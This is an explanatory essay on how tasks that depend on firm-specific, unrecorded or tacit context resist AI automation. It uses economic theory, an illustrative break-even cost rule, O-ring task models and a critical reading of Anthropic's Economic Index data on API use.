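# Which knowledge-work tasks depend on proprietary context, and what that means for AI's effect on jobs

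## What is proprietary context, and what forms does it take?

Proprietary context is information that a task requires but no public source contains, because it is held within one firm or by that firm's staff and clients. Examples include the discount a salesperson promised a customer last spring and the reason a payroll program still runs a step that looks pointless. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained mostly on text that circulates outside any single company, so they lack this kind of information when they start an office task. Much office work seems to depend on it, so a common argument in the debate about AI and jobs is that such work will be slow to automate, however capable the models become. The argument is hard to judge when "context" is used to mean several things at once.

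*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people and companies use Anthropic's AI model Claude, describes two tasks that help to distinguish those things. One is refactoring a module in a complex software project, which means rewriting one part of a program without changing what it does. Claude may have to explore the entire codebase to see what to change and where, but if a company keeps its code in a central repository, access is "in principle straightforward". The other is developing a sales strategy for a key account, a customer large enough that losing it would hurt the firm. Some of the material is in the customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database where sales staff log their contacts and deals. The rest is in the minds of account executives, marketers and people outside the firm.

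Both tasks depend on proprietary context. A competitor can't read the firm's code or the client's history. The tasks differ in where that information is kept and what state it is in.

### Context, skill, expertise and data

Context means the particular facts, history, preferences and constraints that a task needs beyond general skill. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) builds an economic model on this division, in which a successful decision combines general knowledge shared by a whole community with knowledge of one person's own situation. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from the Stone Center, the MIT centre that circulated the model, gives the example of an investor. Anyone can look up how stocks differ from treasury bonds, but a good investment decision also depends on the investor's tolerance for risk, planning horizon and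 other income. According to *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critical appraisal of the model, the decisive assumption is that the two kinds of knowledge are complements and can replace each other only to a limited extent. On that assumption, a brilliant negotiator who knows nothing about the client can't arrange a good deal, and neither can a receptionist who has heard every conversation but doesn't know how to structure a contract.

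Domain expertise is harder to distinguish from proprietary context, since it also takes years to acquire. In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, a paper about where engineers end up solving technical problems, von Hippel (1994) quotes the economist Richard Nelson, who called generic knowledge "the stock in trade of professionals in a field". Professionals share a way of describing this knowledge, so they can easily pass it to colleagues elsewhere. Specific designs and practices are much harder to pass on. One rough test, then, is whether a good hire from a competitor would bring the knowledge along on the first day. That person would already know how to run a contract negotiation, which is expertise, but not that this client's lawyers always reopen the liability clause in the final week, which is context.

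Becker (1964), in *Investment in Human Capital*, drew a similar line for training. General training is useful in many firms. A machinist who learned the trade in the army, for example, can find work in steel and aircraft companies. Specific training produces firm-specific human capital, knowledge that raises a worker's productivity more in the firm that provides it than anywhere else. Becker counted the effort of familiarizing new employees with an organization as specific training. Firm-specific human capital overlaps with proprietary context, but a contract in a filing cabinet is proprietary context without being human capital, and some of what an employee knows about a firm's affairs is worth money elsewhere. Becker quotes the economist Alfred Marshall on the head clerk of a business, whose acquaintance "with men and things" is sometimes useless outside it and sometimes worth a high price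 to rival firms. An account executive's knowledge of how a big client buys would be valuable to rivals in the same way.

Context also differs from raw data. Suppose the CRM entry for a failed deal reads "lost: price", but the account executive knows that the client's head of purchasing was still angry about a late delivery and would have refused any price. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026), a proposal for a company-wide knowledge system and so not a neutral source, calls this "the gap between what the CRM registers and what actually happened". Hayek (1945) had already made the point in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an essay against central economic planning. He argued that "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" cannot reach a planner as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together items that differ in location or quality, and a decision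 may depend on those differences.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reply that this is no longer true of much local knowledge. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but machine learning at Walmart's headquarters can now reverse that advantage using detailed till records. This is a strong reply to Hayek's objection to averages, because the tills record every sale individually. But they don't record why people bought something. For ice cream, with millions of purchases, knowing what people bought is enough. A key account may produce only a dozen deals in ten years, and a strategist mostly wants to know the reasons behind them.

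The same division appears in a working security product. *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (2026) describes earlier tools that already had knowledge of threats (expertise) and machines' reports of their own state (data) but lacked organizational context. The paper calls this lack the "organizational context gap".

### Five forms of context

Proprietary context comes in at least five forms, and each poses a different obstacle for a machine. The entries for the two tasks are illustrative.

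| Form | In the module change | In the account strategy | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded and accessible | Source code, tests, change history | Past orders, logged meetings | Finding what matters and spotting what is out of date |
| Recorded but restricted | A supplier's code under a confidentiality agreement | Another client's contract terms | Permission |
| Unrecorded but easy to state | An odd step stays because one customer relies on it | The client's finance chief leaves in March | Somebody has to ask, or think to mention it |
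| Tacit | A maintainer's feel for which parts break together | A sense of when this buyer is bluffing | The person who knows it cannot spell it out |
| Not yet in existence | What the team decides when two requirements clash | What the client says at the next meeting | There is nothing to retrieve |

Firms tend to have more on file than they remember. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes company archives of business processes that hold variants, reference versions and accounts of practices that have outlasted the computer systems they once ran on. A general-purpose model is unlikely to have been trained on any of it. The volume of such archives used to be the main difficulty, but it is becoming less of one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig estimate that a model in 2025 could consider between several hundred and a couple of thousand pages at once, with search tools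 to fetch more. Outdated material is a harder problem. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, Shaw (2026) observes that documentation is hard to create and quickly becomes obsolete. Shaw also distinguishes "implicit" context, which no document states but which a reader could in principle infer from other documents, for instance by piecing together old notes and conversations. The better a machine is at inference, the more of this context counts as recorded, provided the machine has access to the internal discussions.

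An AI system may not have access to proprietary context. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that privacy law, rules that keep data in one country and limits on the purposes data may serve can all block large central pools of information, and von Hippel adds that an owner may charge for access. A more capable model does not remove any of these barriers. The same rules apply to people, but they affect people differently. If a contract forbids a firm to use one client's prices in dealing with another, an account executive who worked on both deals must comply but still remembers the prices, whereas the firm can keep the file away from an AI system altogether.

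Other context is missing because writing it down isn't worth the effort. Serôdio, in *Is AI the new breadwinner?*, distinguishes this from knowledge that nobody could write down. Recording the first kind takes only effort, but it can still be difficult because the context holder (the person who has the unrecorded context) often doesn't know that it matters. Von Hippel quotes a scientist on the difficulty of copying another laboratory's gravity-wave detector. The way the original builder glued on the sensors might be critical, and he might forget to mention that his technician always weighs them down with a copy of the journal *Physical Review*. Mentioning it would take five seconds, but nobody outside the laboratory would know to ask.

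The food company NotCo used an AI system, Giuseppe, to search ingredient data, chemical analyses and earlier recipes for plant combinations that would imitate milk. One early formula included dill, which turned the milk green. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2026), in *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral*, use the case to show that a machine given all of a company's documents can still lack what everyone who works there finds too obvious to mention. That milk shouldn't be green is common knowledge, which a language model trained on ordinary text would have. But offices also have unstated knowledge that appears in no public text. Some of it matters for building agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026) reports that the engineers who build them typically have no direct access to a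 department's informal rules and exceptions, and that their agents behave correctly in ideal scenarios but break down in real ones.

Von Hippel called the general problem "stickiness", which he defined as the extra expense of moving a piece of information to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. The same information is more expensive to transfer to someone who lacks the background knowledge. The economist David Teece studied 26 international transfers of technology in which both sides cooperated fully, and found that passing on the know-how, leaving aside blueprints and equipment, took between 2 and 59 percent of total project costs, with an average of 19 percent. Those were industrial projects of the 1970s and earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about a sales office. They do show that explaining things can be expensive even when people are willing and have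 good documents. Context cost is a somewhat wider idea than stickiness. It covers what a firm pays to collect the context a task needs, record it, clear it for use and keep it current.

People cannot fully explain their tacit knowledge, even when asked. *The Tacit Dimension* (Polanyi, 1966) puts it as "We can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) had earlier argued that being able to ride a bicycle does not enable a person to tell anyone how to keep balance on it. People also follow rules they are unaware of. For example, swimmers stay afloat partly because they never quite empty their lungs, and few of them know it. Shaw recalls visiting a chemical plant that had just moved its operators into a central control room with data from the whole site. Control improved less than the company expected. Experienced operators had been catching trouble early by noticing a new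 smell or a change of sound as they walked the floor, which they no longer did after the move.

For decades tacit knowledge looked like a firm limit on automation, because programmers had to write the rules and nobody could state them. Machine learning removed that limit, because models pick up patterns from examples. Chatterji, who is also OpenAI's chief economist, and colleagues argue that machines now hold tacit knowledge of their own. NotCo's chefs passed on part of their judgement to Giuseppe by rating and correcting recipes, without writing down what milk should be like. How well a model can learn a piece of tacit knowledge therefore depends largely on how many recorded examples of it exist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that models do well on common cases and worse on rare ones, and that they predict highly idiosyncratic preferences poorly. They expect the gap to narrow as models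 learn to generalize from fewer examples. One client's temperament, seen across a dozen negotiations, is an extremely rare and idiosyncratic case.

The last kind is context that nobody has yet. Hayek thought the economy kept running through adjustments made every day "in the light of circumstances not known the day before", as when one supplier fails to deliver and another steps in. In the sales task, the client mentions over lunch that a merger is coming, which makes half the strategy obsolete. Even a complete archive would not have included this news. A machine can still get it in time if somebody passes it on or if the machine is part of the conversation. But some context doesn't exist until someone makes a decision. For example, the firm may not have decided how low a price it will accept to keep this client, and until a person with the authority does so, neither a machine nor a colleague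 can find out the answer.

The module change belongs mostly, though not entirely, in the top row of the table. Shaw points out that designers' reasons often survive only as oral history within a project. In several papers at a 2026 conference on software architecture, researchers used AI to work out a program's design from its code. They largely succeeded in recovering the modules and their dependencies, but largely failed to recover the ideas behind that structure. Shaw also recounts the story of an engineer in semiconductor manufacturing who changed some data that his software collected for internal use only. Other users complained because they had come to rely on that data without his knowledge. Nothing in his own code could have warned him, or an AI system doing the same job. Routine changes are safer because, by Shaw's account, AI tools do well when new software closely resembles existing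 software.

### Proprietary is not the same as tacit

Writers on business AI often use "tacit" for anything missing from a database. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* places a company's tacit knowledge in Slack threads, voice notes and recorded calls, all of which are records. Appel and colleagues apply the word to whatever the account team carries in its head, though an account executive could tell a colleague in one sentence that the finance chief is leaving. This loose usage matters because "proprietary" describes who has the knowledge and "tacit" describes whether anyone can put it into words, and knowledge can be one without being the other.

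Serôdio uses sourdough bread as an example of knowledge that is tacit and belongs to nobody. During the Covid lockdowns, millions of people followed free recipes timed to the minute, and most struggled, because bakers learn the right stickiness of the dough by failing. Serôdio's opposite example is Chartreuse, a liqueur that Carthusian monks make from 130 plants using an eighteenth-century recipe. Making it may also take craft, but the formula can be written down, and secrecy keeps it from competitors. The order entrusts the complete formula to only two monks at a time and forbids them to travel together.

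A restaurant chain's operating manual is closed to outsiders but entirely written down. Goldfarb uses this example in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* to challenge Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, in which local managers hold the unwritten knowledge and AI transfers it to headquarters. Goldfarb replies that in a franchise the local routines are often codified, while much of the tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply chains for instance, is at headquarters. Seniority and distance from the customer are poor guides to whether a piece of context is written down or tacit.

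*Collected Papers of Eric von Hippel* treats tacit information as a subset of sticky information, and other kinds of sticky information call for other remedies. A firm that owns a manual can give it to an AI system immediately. Any developer can train a model on a tacit skill if enough public examples exist. An account executive's sense of when a particular buyer is bluffing is both proprietary and tacit, because the executive cannot write it down and no one outside the relationship has examples to learn from.

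## Why would work that depends on proprietary context resist automation?

The usual argument that proprietary context protects office work is about cost more than about what machines can do. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The quality of some office work depends on context that belongs to one firm, client or moment.
2. A model trained on public material lacks that context.
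3. Supplying the context costs something, and better models do not by themselves reduce that cost.
4. For some tasks the cost exceeds what the firm would save through automation.
5. So people keep those tasks.

Proprietary context improves an account strategy, but plenty of other work doesn't need it. Nobody needs a firm's history to convert its price list from dollars to euros, for example, and only measurement can show how much context adds to a given task. A firm can also redesign a task so that it needs less context. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Mrs. Fields Cookies did this in the 1980s, when it used a computer system at headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, which varieties it should push and when it should hand out free samples. Those decisions no longer relied on a shop manager's feel for the neighbourhood. A software supplier could do something similar by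 renewing every contract at list price, which takes no knowledge of the client. It would lose some clients who would have stayed for a discount, but it would still be better off if the lost profit came to less than the cost of negotiating.

Models lack proprietary context almost by definition, but this alone doesn't show that the work will resist automation. A model trained on a lot of text about how companies buy software can guess what a typical client wants, and many clients are typical. After adopting a model, a firm can also give it files, notes and corrections, so the argument depends on how much money and effort this takes and what the firm gets in return.

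### A break-even rule

A firm gains by automating a task when

n·w·h > K + n·a

where n is the number of times a year the firm does the task, w is the hourly wage, h is the hours each one takes, K is the yearly context cost, and a is the cost per task of running the AI system, checking its work and dealing with its errors. The left side is what the firm pays people to do the work now. The right side is what it would pay to have a machine do it.

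The two cases below are invented. Invoice coding means assigning each supplier's bill to the right budget line. The proprietary context is the firm's own bookkeeping habits, such as which office charges its courier fees to marketing. Account renewal means preparing and negotiating a new contract with a large client.

| | Invoice coding | Account renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year (n) | 10,000 | 4 |
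| Hourly wage (w) | $40 | $80 |
| Hours per task (h) | 0.2 | 20 |
| Yearly context cost (K) | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Running, checking and errors, per task (a) | $1 | $100 |
| Cost with people (n·w·h) | $80,000 | $6,400 |
| Cost with AI (K + n·a) | $40,000 | $20,400 |

Automating the invoices saves $40,000 a year, while automating the renewals loses $14,000, because the firm handles far more invoices. The context costs $3 for each of the 10,000 invoices, and automation saves $7 per invoice on labour after running costs. The context for the renewals costs less in total, but with only four renewals it comes to $5,000 each, against a saving of $1,500. The firm would need at least 14 such renewals a year for automation to save money.

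Suppose the AI became free to run and never made a mistake, so that a fell to zero. The renewals would still cost $20,000 to automate and $6,400 to leave alone. So if context is the expensive part, a cheaper or more capable model doesn't change the decision. If K instead falls to $4,000, automating costs $4,400 in total and saves the firm $2,000 a year. Automating saves money whenever K is below $6,000.

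K could fall that far even if collecting context cost the same. The rule charges all of K to one task, which is unrealistic for an account executive, who uses the same knowledge of the client to forecast sales, handle complaints, draft contracts and prepare for calls. If five tasks share the $20,000 equally, each task's share is $4,000. So a job whose tasks all depend on the same context is easier to automate than the renewal case suggests, provided the firm automates several of them together.

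The rule also leaves out the mistakes that people make. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) build a fuller version of the comparison, which spreads the fixed cost of an AI system over the number of times the firm uses it and then adjusts both sides for risk. The human risks include errors, absence and resignation, and the AI risks are unreliability, breaches of regulation and damage to the firm's reputation. Their work is theoretical and uses no data from firms, but the adjustment matters a great deal for renewals. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an account brings in $300,000 of profit and the AI is one percentage point more likely than the executive to lose it. That adds $3,000 to the expected cost of each renewal the AI handles, while the executive's time costs only $1,600, so the firm would leave the work to the executive even if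 supplying the context cost nothing.

### Learning from examples

Tacit knowledge once seemed to make some of this work impossible to automate at any price. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, used Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell to explain why computers had taken over payroll but could not organize a closet. Autor cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the real cost of a standard set of computations had fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand. Tasks that needed common sense had still barely been automated, because nobody could state the rules for doing them.

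Machines can now learn from examples, an approach that Autor described in 2014. It has since worked well enough that being unable to write down how a task is done is no longer a reason to think the task is safe from automation.

However, examples also cost money, because the people who produce them have to be paid. At NotCo, chefs taught the AI system Giuseppe by correcting its recipes. By 2021, more than twenty chefs and food scientists were working with it and testing over a hundred recipes a month, according to Chatterji and colleagues. Once the system was trained, though, copying it was cheap, and NotCo now offers it to other manufacturers. In 2025 the chocolate maker Barry Callebaut announced a partnership to use it for new recipes.

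Examples are also much easier to collect in some jobs than in others. A firm that codes 10,000 invoices a year gets 10,000 new worked examples in a ledger it would have kept anyway, while a firm that handles four renewals a year gets only four. High volume therefore helps automation both by spreading the context cost over more tasks and by making the context cheaper to collect. The break-even rule treats n and K as independent, so it understates the gap between high-volume and low-volume work.

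The gap may be temporary. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines become more productive as data accumulate. Under its assumptions, automation eventually reaches every task. When tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for another, the automated share only grows, and capital goes disproportionately to the tasks with the least data. But this is a long-run result, and a particular client may not last that long. The head of purchasing will probably retire before four renewals a year add up to a useful set of examples. The firm could pool examples from all its clients, but that would teach a machine how buyers generally bluff, which an experienced salesperson from a competitor already knows.

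Documents without examples can leave out much of what experienced workers know. Serôdio describes a chipmaker moving a production process to a new plant with identical equipment and written procedures. The share of usable chips can start out tens of percentage points lower, because engineers at the old plant had learned, for example, which pattern of defects on a wafer points to contamination. Serôdio gives no source for the size of the gap, and a machine with both plants' sensor data might learn some of those patterns itself. The case still shows why K has to include more than the cost of handing over the manuals.

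### New employees start without context too

New account executives also start out knowing nothing about the client, yet firms hire them all the time, so a lack of context at the start doesn't by itself rule a worker out. The break-even rule includes the executive's hours on each renewal but omits the months the firm spent getting that person up to speed. If bringing in an executive costs $30,000 and the executive stays five years, the firm pays $6,000 a year for context. Charging all of that to the renewals would nearly double their cost, to $12,400, which is still less than $20,400 but much closer to it.

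The usual reply is that people pick up context while they work, so the firm gets both renewals and learning from the same hours. The best-known version is Patel (2025), *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He scored them five out of ten, but was more frustrated that they never got better at working for him. He thinks people are useful mainly because of "their ability to build up context", learn from their failures and make small improvements as they practise.

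Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching a child the saxophone. Normally the child blows, hears the result and adjusts. If the teacher instead sent each student away after the first mistake and wrote better instructions for the next one, no set of instructions would ever be good enough, Patel argues, yet this is how people were trying to teach language models. After he rewrote several paragraphs of an essay, a model's suggestions for the next ones improved, but it lost everything it had learned about his taste when the session ended. Software that summarized long sessions helped only partly. Anthropic's coding tool would often undo an improvement that he and the tool had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

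Patel was arguing against two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who had appeared on the podcast. Bricken held that data on office tasks are so valuable and so easy to collect that firms would automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress stopped. In terms of the break-even rule, he was assuming that K is low. Patel thought that without further progress less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because a system that can't build up context can't work as an employee. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor with six months on the job would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

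This is one person's experience with the models of mid-2025, and models have improved so much since then that the five out of ten is surely out of date. It is harder to establish whether an agent in late 2026 is better at a particular job in its sixth month than in its first. It can be if a firm has the agent keep notes and reread them, or retrains the model on its staff's corrections, as NotCo did. *Context Engineering*, an early-2026 essay by someone who builds AI systems for legal work, describes a market for this kind of training, in which Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion, recruits experts to train models through evaluation and feedback. But what a model learns this way is fixed once it is trained, while a client's circumstances keep changing. According to the essay, practitioners therefore tend to use training for stable professional knowledge and supply the changing particulars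 with each task.

In both arrangements, people decide what to record, which corrections count and when a note is out of date. Patel's editors did this for themselves, by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. Neither *Context Engineering* nor Chatterji and colleagues' account of NotCo describes an agent that does this unprompted over months of ordinary office work. This evidence suggests that agents have become fairly good at keeping context but still depend heavily on people to get it.

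If agents do learn to pick up context for themselves, Patel expects the effect to be sudden, because copies of one model could pool what they learn in different jobs, which human executives can't do. But copies could mostly pool proprietary context only within a firm. If a copy learned how low one supplier will go on price, neither that supplier nor its rival would sign a contract that let it share this with the rival's copy.

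### Can headquarters collect it all?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the most ambitious objection. They argue that AI will move local knowledge to the centre of the firm, and that decision-making will move there too. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, each with a shop and some knowledge of its neighbourhood. A shop is worth nothing to anyone without that knowledge. As long as managers can't pass the knowledge on, the firm does best if they control their own shops, because managers who benefit personally from knowing the neighbourhood will put more effort into learning about it.

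Once AI can record the knowledge and send it elsewhere, the manager loses that advantage, and the choice depends on how much the firm gains from coordination. Centralizing is certain to be better when

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both shops together, and α is the share of that effort's value, from 0 to 1, that the manager could realize without headquarters. If managers can realize half of the value alone, coordination has to make their effort more than two and a half times as productive. If they can realize none of it, any gain is enough. The required gain is larger when headquarters can take in only limited information. If there are a hundred shops, managers can realize nothing alone, and headquarters can follow only ten shops, coordination would have to make their effort more than ten times as productive.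 AI reduces this required gain too, because it lets headquarters follow all hundred shops.

The knowledge becomes portable when firms digitize old records, when models learn experts' habits from call transcripts and eye-tracking data, and when some systems find patterns that no employee knew about. Much of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's supporting evidence comes from retailing, where Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987 and later had central managers choose what each store stocked. This is good evidence that firms centralize when they can, but weak evidence about renewals, because most of it predates language models and comes from a business that makes the same few decisions millions of times.

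*Context Engineering* is a direct reply to them. It objects that their model treats knowledge as either stuck in someone's head or fully available to headquarters, with no loss or cost in recording it. The title is Anthropic's name for the work of selecting, structuring and updating the information that reaches a model, and the essay argues that this work has a lasting cost. Its author earns a living from this work, which is a reason for some caution, but the central example is persuasive. A startup's legal team spent three years agreeing to risky contract terms because the company needed the customers. The contracts are all on file, but none of them records why the team accepted those terms. A model that learns from them will mistake the risky terms for the company's standards and offer them to the next customer, unless someone who was there tells it which contracts to ignore.

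Another example in the essay supports the author's case less well. The author built a system to analyse hundreds of sales calls, which took a good deal of human judgement about what to filter out and what the company wanted to know. The system then found that prospects in one part of the market kept describing the same unmet need in nearly the same words. No one on the team had noticed, because the pattern couldn't be seen in any single call. The central system now had context that none of the salespeople had, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig would predict.

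Goldfarb counters that if AI can carry unwritten knowledge from shops to headquarters, it can also carry headquarters' knowledge to the shops. A local restaurant owner could then forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. This is a good argument about who will run the economy, but it doesn't make people who rely on context for job security any safer, because the knowledge spreads beyond its original holder in either case.

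The premise that better models do not reduce context cost is therefore too strong, because they already make it cheaper to transcribe calls, search archives and spot contradictions between documents. But the startup's lawyer would still need an hour to explain the old contracts, however good the model. How much of K disappears depends on which of the five forms the context takes. *Context Engineering* adds that the cost recurs because firms try each better model on harder tasks that need new context. That may well be true of a firm's total spending, but it doesn't protect any particular task from automation, because that task's context cost can fall every year even as the total rises.

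### How one missing input can block a whole task

So far we have treated a task as something a machine either does or doesn't do. But most office tasks have several steps, and often only one needs proprietary context. If a machine does the other steps, whether it produces most of the task's value depends on how the steps combine.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that in much production the contributions of different tasks multiply. He named the idea after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Autor explains, in a passage reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, that the whole process fails if any one step fails, and that making one step more reliable makes improvements in all the others more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the idea to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. They conclude that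 the common measures of a job's exposure to AI, which in effect average over its tasks, overstate how many people will lose their work.

Suppose renewing a client's contract takes four steps, each scored from 0 to 1: pulling the client's history, drafting the proposal, setting the price and preparing the negotiation. The AI scores 0.95 on three of them but only 0.2 on the price, because it doesn't know what a salesperson promised this client last spring. If the steps multiply, its score for the whole job is 0.17, even though its average of 0.76 makes it look nearly capable. A better model that does the other three steps perfectly raises the product only to 0.20, whereas telling the original model about the promise, so that its price also scores 0.95, raises it to 0.81. The scores are invented, but whenever steps multiply and missing context holds back one of them, improving the AI's general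 ability helps much less than supplying the missing fact.

The missing fact blocks the task only if nobody supplies it. If the context is easy to state and the agent knows what it is missing, it can send the salesperson a one-line question and continue. The problem is more serious when the agent doesn't know about the promise, or when it needs a judgement that the person with the context can't put into a message.

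How much work AI can do without interruption also depends on where the missing step falls. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, with full automation occurring in unbroken chains of steps done by AI. If only the last step needs the executive, everything before it can form one chain. But setting the price in the middle splits the work into two shorter chains, with a handover to the executive, who has to read in and decide, and another back to AI. A firm may therefore sensibly give AI a step that a person would do better, because that keeps the chain whole.

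Even where proprietary context keeps a person in a task, the task changes. A manager who spends less time on scheduling, for example, can give more attention to a difficult negotiation. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism, which Gans describes in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. In their model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among the steps of a task, and the quality of each step rises in proportion to the time spent on it. If a machine takes over three of four equal steps, the worker has four times as long for the last one and does it four times as well. The model multiplies the quality of the steps together, so the machine could do its three at only 63 percent of the worker's former quality without any overall loss (0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 × 4 ≈ 1). Strict proportion is a generous assumption, because an executive who already knows about a promise made last spring gains nothing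 by thinking about it for another fifteen hours.

Automating a task can also be worth less to a firm that still needs a person for the rest of the job. The break-even rule values 20 saved hours at $1,600, but if the executive is salaried, the firm gains that amount only if it can use the hours for something else or stop paying for them. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, gives the example of a task that would cost $10 million to automate. If 19 other tasks in the job still need a person, the firm spends the money and keeps paying the salary. If this is the last task that needs a person, automating it also eliminates the salary, so the firm has a much stronger reason to do it.

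A task that depends on proprietary context is safest from automation while the rest of the job also needs a person, and it becomes more attractive to automate as machines take over the work around it. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms can adopt automation in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the return on automating the others. Bundling also lets a firm spread the cost of supplying context across several tasks. A firm that would never spend $20,000 to automate four renewals might spend it to automate the renewals, forecasts, complaints, contract drafts and call preparation together.

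## What do companies that use AI report about missing context?

If the difficulty of supplying context determines which tasks firms automate, there should be signs of it in what they send to AI models. Appel and colleagues looked for such signs in business use of Claude from August 2025 and concluded that access to information might limit the use of AI for complex tasks more than the models' abilities do. Their data are too indirect to establish this, and interviews and surveys from 2026 point to several other obstacles that more information would not remove.

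### How much text companies give Claude

Companies can build Claude into their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model and use the reply. Appel and colleagues randomly sampled a million of these exchanges from customers who accounted for about half the use of Anthropic's own API. They used Claude to match each exchange to a task in O*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. About 44 percent matched computing and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, and roughly 10 percent matched office and administrative tasks.

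In 77 percent of the exchanges, the customer handed over a task with little or no back-and-forth, which Appel and colleagues class as automation. Only 12 percent looked like collaboration, whereas in Claude's chat product the split was nearly even. The 77 percent is a share of single exchanges, not of the work these companies now do without people. Most of the exchanges were between a program and a model, where little back-and-forth is to be expected. Someone may have spent a week assembling the input, and someone else may check the output.

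To study context, they compared the amount of text going in with the amount coming out. For each O*NET task, they divided the average length of the inputs, including instructions, files and data, by the average across all tasks. As an invented example, if inputs for drafting contracts average 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the average across all tasks is 2,000, drafting contracts has an input index of 1.5. They calculated an output index the same way, using the length of Claude's replies.

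They then fitted a straight line through about 2,050 tasks, with both indices on a logarithmic scale:

ln(output index) = constant + 0.38 × ln(input index)

The slope is an elasticity, so tasks with 1 percent more input tend to have 0.38 percent more output, and tasks with twice the input tend to have only about 30 percent more. Appel and colleagues treat long outputs as a sign of complex work, so they take the low slope as evidence that complex tasks "require disproportionately more context". They infer that companies with scattered information will struggle to use AI for sophisticated work.

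The slope doesn't show this. The line predicts output from input, while the claim is about how much input a complex output needs. Read backwards, the line seems to imply that doubling the output takes about six times the input. But the tasks scatter widely around it. R², the share of the variation in output length that input length accounts for, is only 0.294. With so much scatter, the line that best predicts input from output has a different slope, which equals R² divided by the original slope:

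0.294 / 0.382 ≈ 0.77

On that line, tasks with twice the output have about 1.7 times as much input text, a less than proportional increase.

Length is also a crude measure of both complexity and context. A long product manual may be mostly boilerplate, while the lowest price a firm should accept from a client is a single number that may be hard to work out. The input measure counts a translator's source text in full, even if the text is public and translating it requires no knowledge of the firm. A salesperson's promise from last spring may be the one fact that matters, but it takes only a sentence to state, so adding it barely changes the index.

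Appel and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that customers pay for every token and so have a reason to send only what the task requires. However, they also found that price has little influence on which tasks companies give to Claude. They estimate that making a task 10 percent cheaper would raise its use by only about 3 percent. Customers who care that little about price may not trim their inputs very carefully. Appel and colleagues also note that some models perform worse on long inputs, which could flatten the line even at a company with perfect records.

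The biggest problem is that a task appears in the data only if some company attempted it. If a firm gives up on automating its account strategy because nobody can supply the client's history, that task never reaches the API. The data could understate how much missing context matters because the worst cases are absent. But tasks that firms avoided because the model reasoned badly are absent too, and the data can't be used to tell the two apart. Appel and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss why the least-used 80 percent of task categories make up only about a tenth of API use. Weak reasoning, inaccessible internal data or a missing regulatory approval could each keep a task out. Some tasks, such as negotiating circus contracts, are also just rare.

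So the regression fits the explanation that missing context is the main constraint, but the results would look much the same if the main constraint were model ability. The context explanation is also convenient for Anthropic, because it would mean the remaining difficulty lies in customers' files rather than in Anthropic's product.

### What the 2026 editions add

The January 2026 edition of the Economic Index (also by Appel and colleagues) covers November 2025. About three-quarters of API exchanges still counted as automation, and the share of office and administrative tasks had risen by three percentage points to 13 percent. Companies were using Claude to sort emails into fixed categories, write cold sales emails, and build and maintain systems that process invoices. The high volume of these tasks makes them better candidates for automation under the break-even rule, but they are also fairly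 easy for a model.

In this edition, Claude also graded its own work, judging that it had completed 67 percent of tasks in the chat product but only 49 percent through the API. Through the API, success fell from around 60 percent on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45 percent on those that would take five hours or more. In chat, it fell much more slowly as tasks got longer. Appel and colleagues suggest that people in a chat can clarify what they want and correct mistakes as they go.

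Some of those corrections must supply context that the first message left out, but others will be complaints about bad arithmetic or clumsy writing, and the data do not separate the two. The comparison is also uneven, because the API sample contains more programming and consists of isolated exchanges, some from the middle of a longer job. The models have improved a great deal since then, so both success rates are out of date, but the advantage of having a person there to answer questions may have lasted longer.

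These numbers also depend on which tasks people bring to Claude. Appel and colleagues point out that people choose partly by guessing whether Claude will succeed and partly by how much trouble the problem is to set up. Much of that trouble is supplying context. If that gets easier, people may bring harder tasks, and the measured success rate could stay flat while AI takes over more work.

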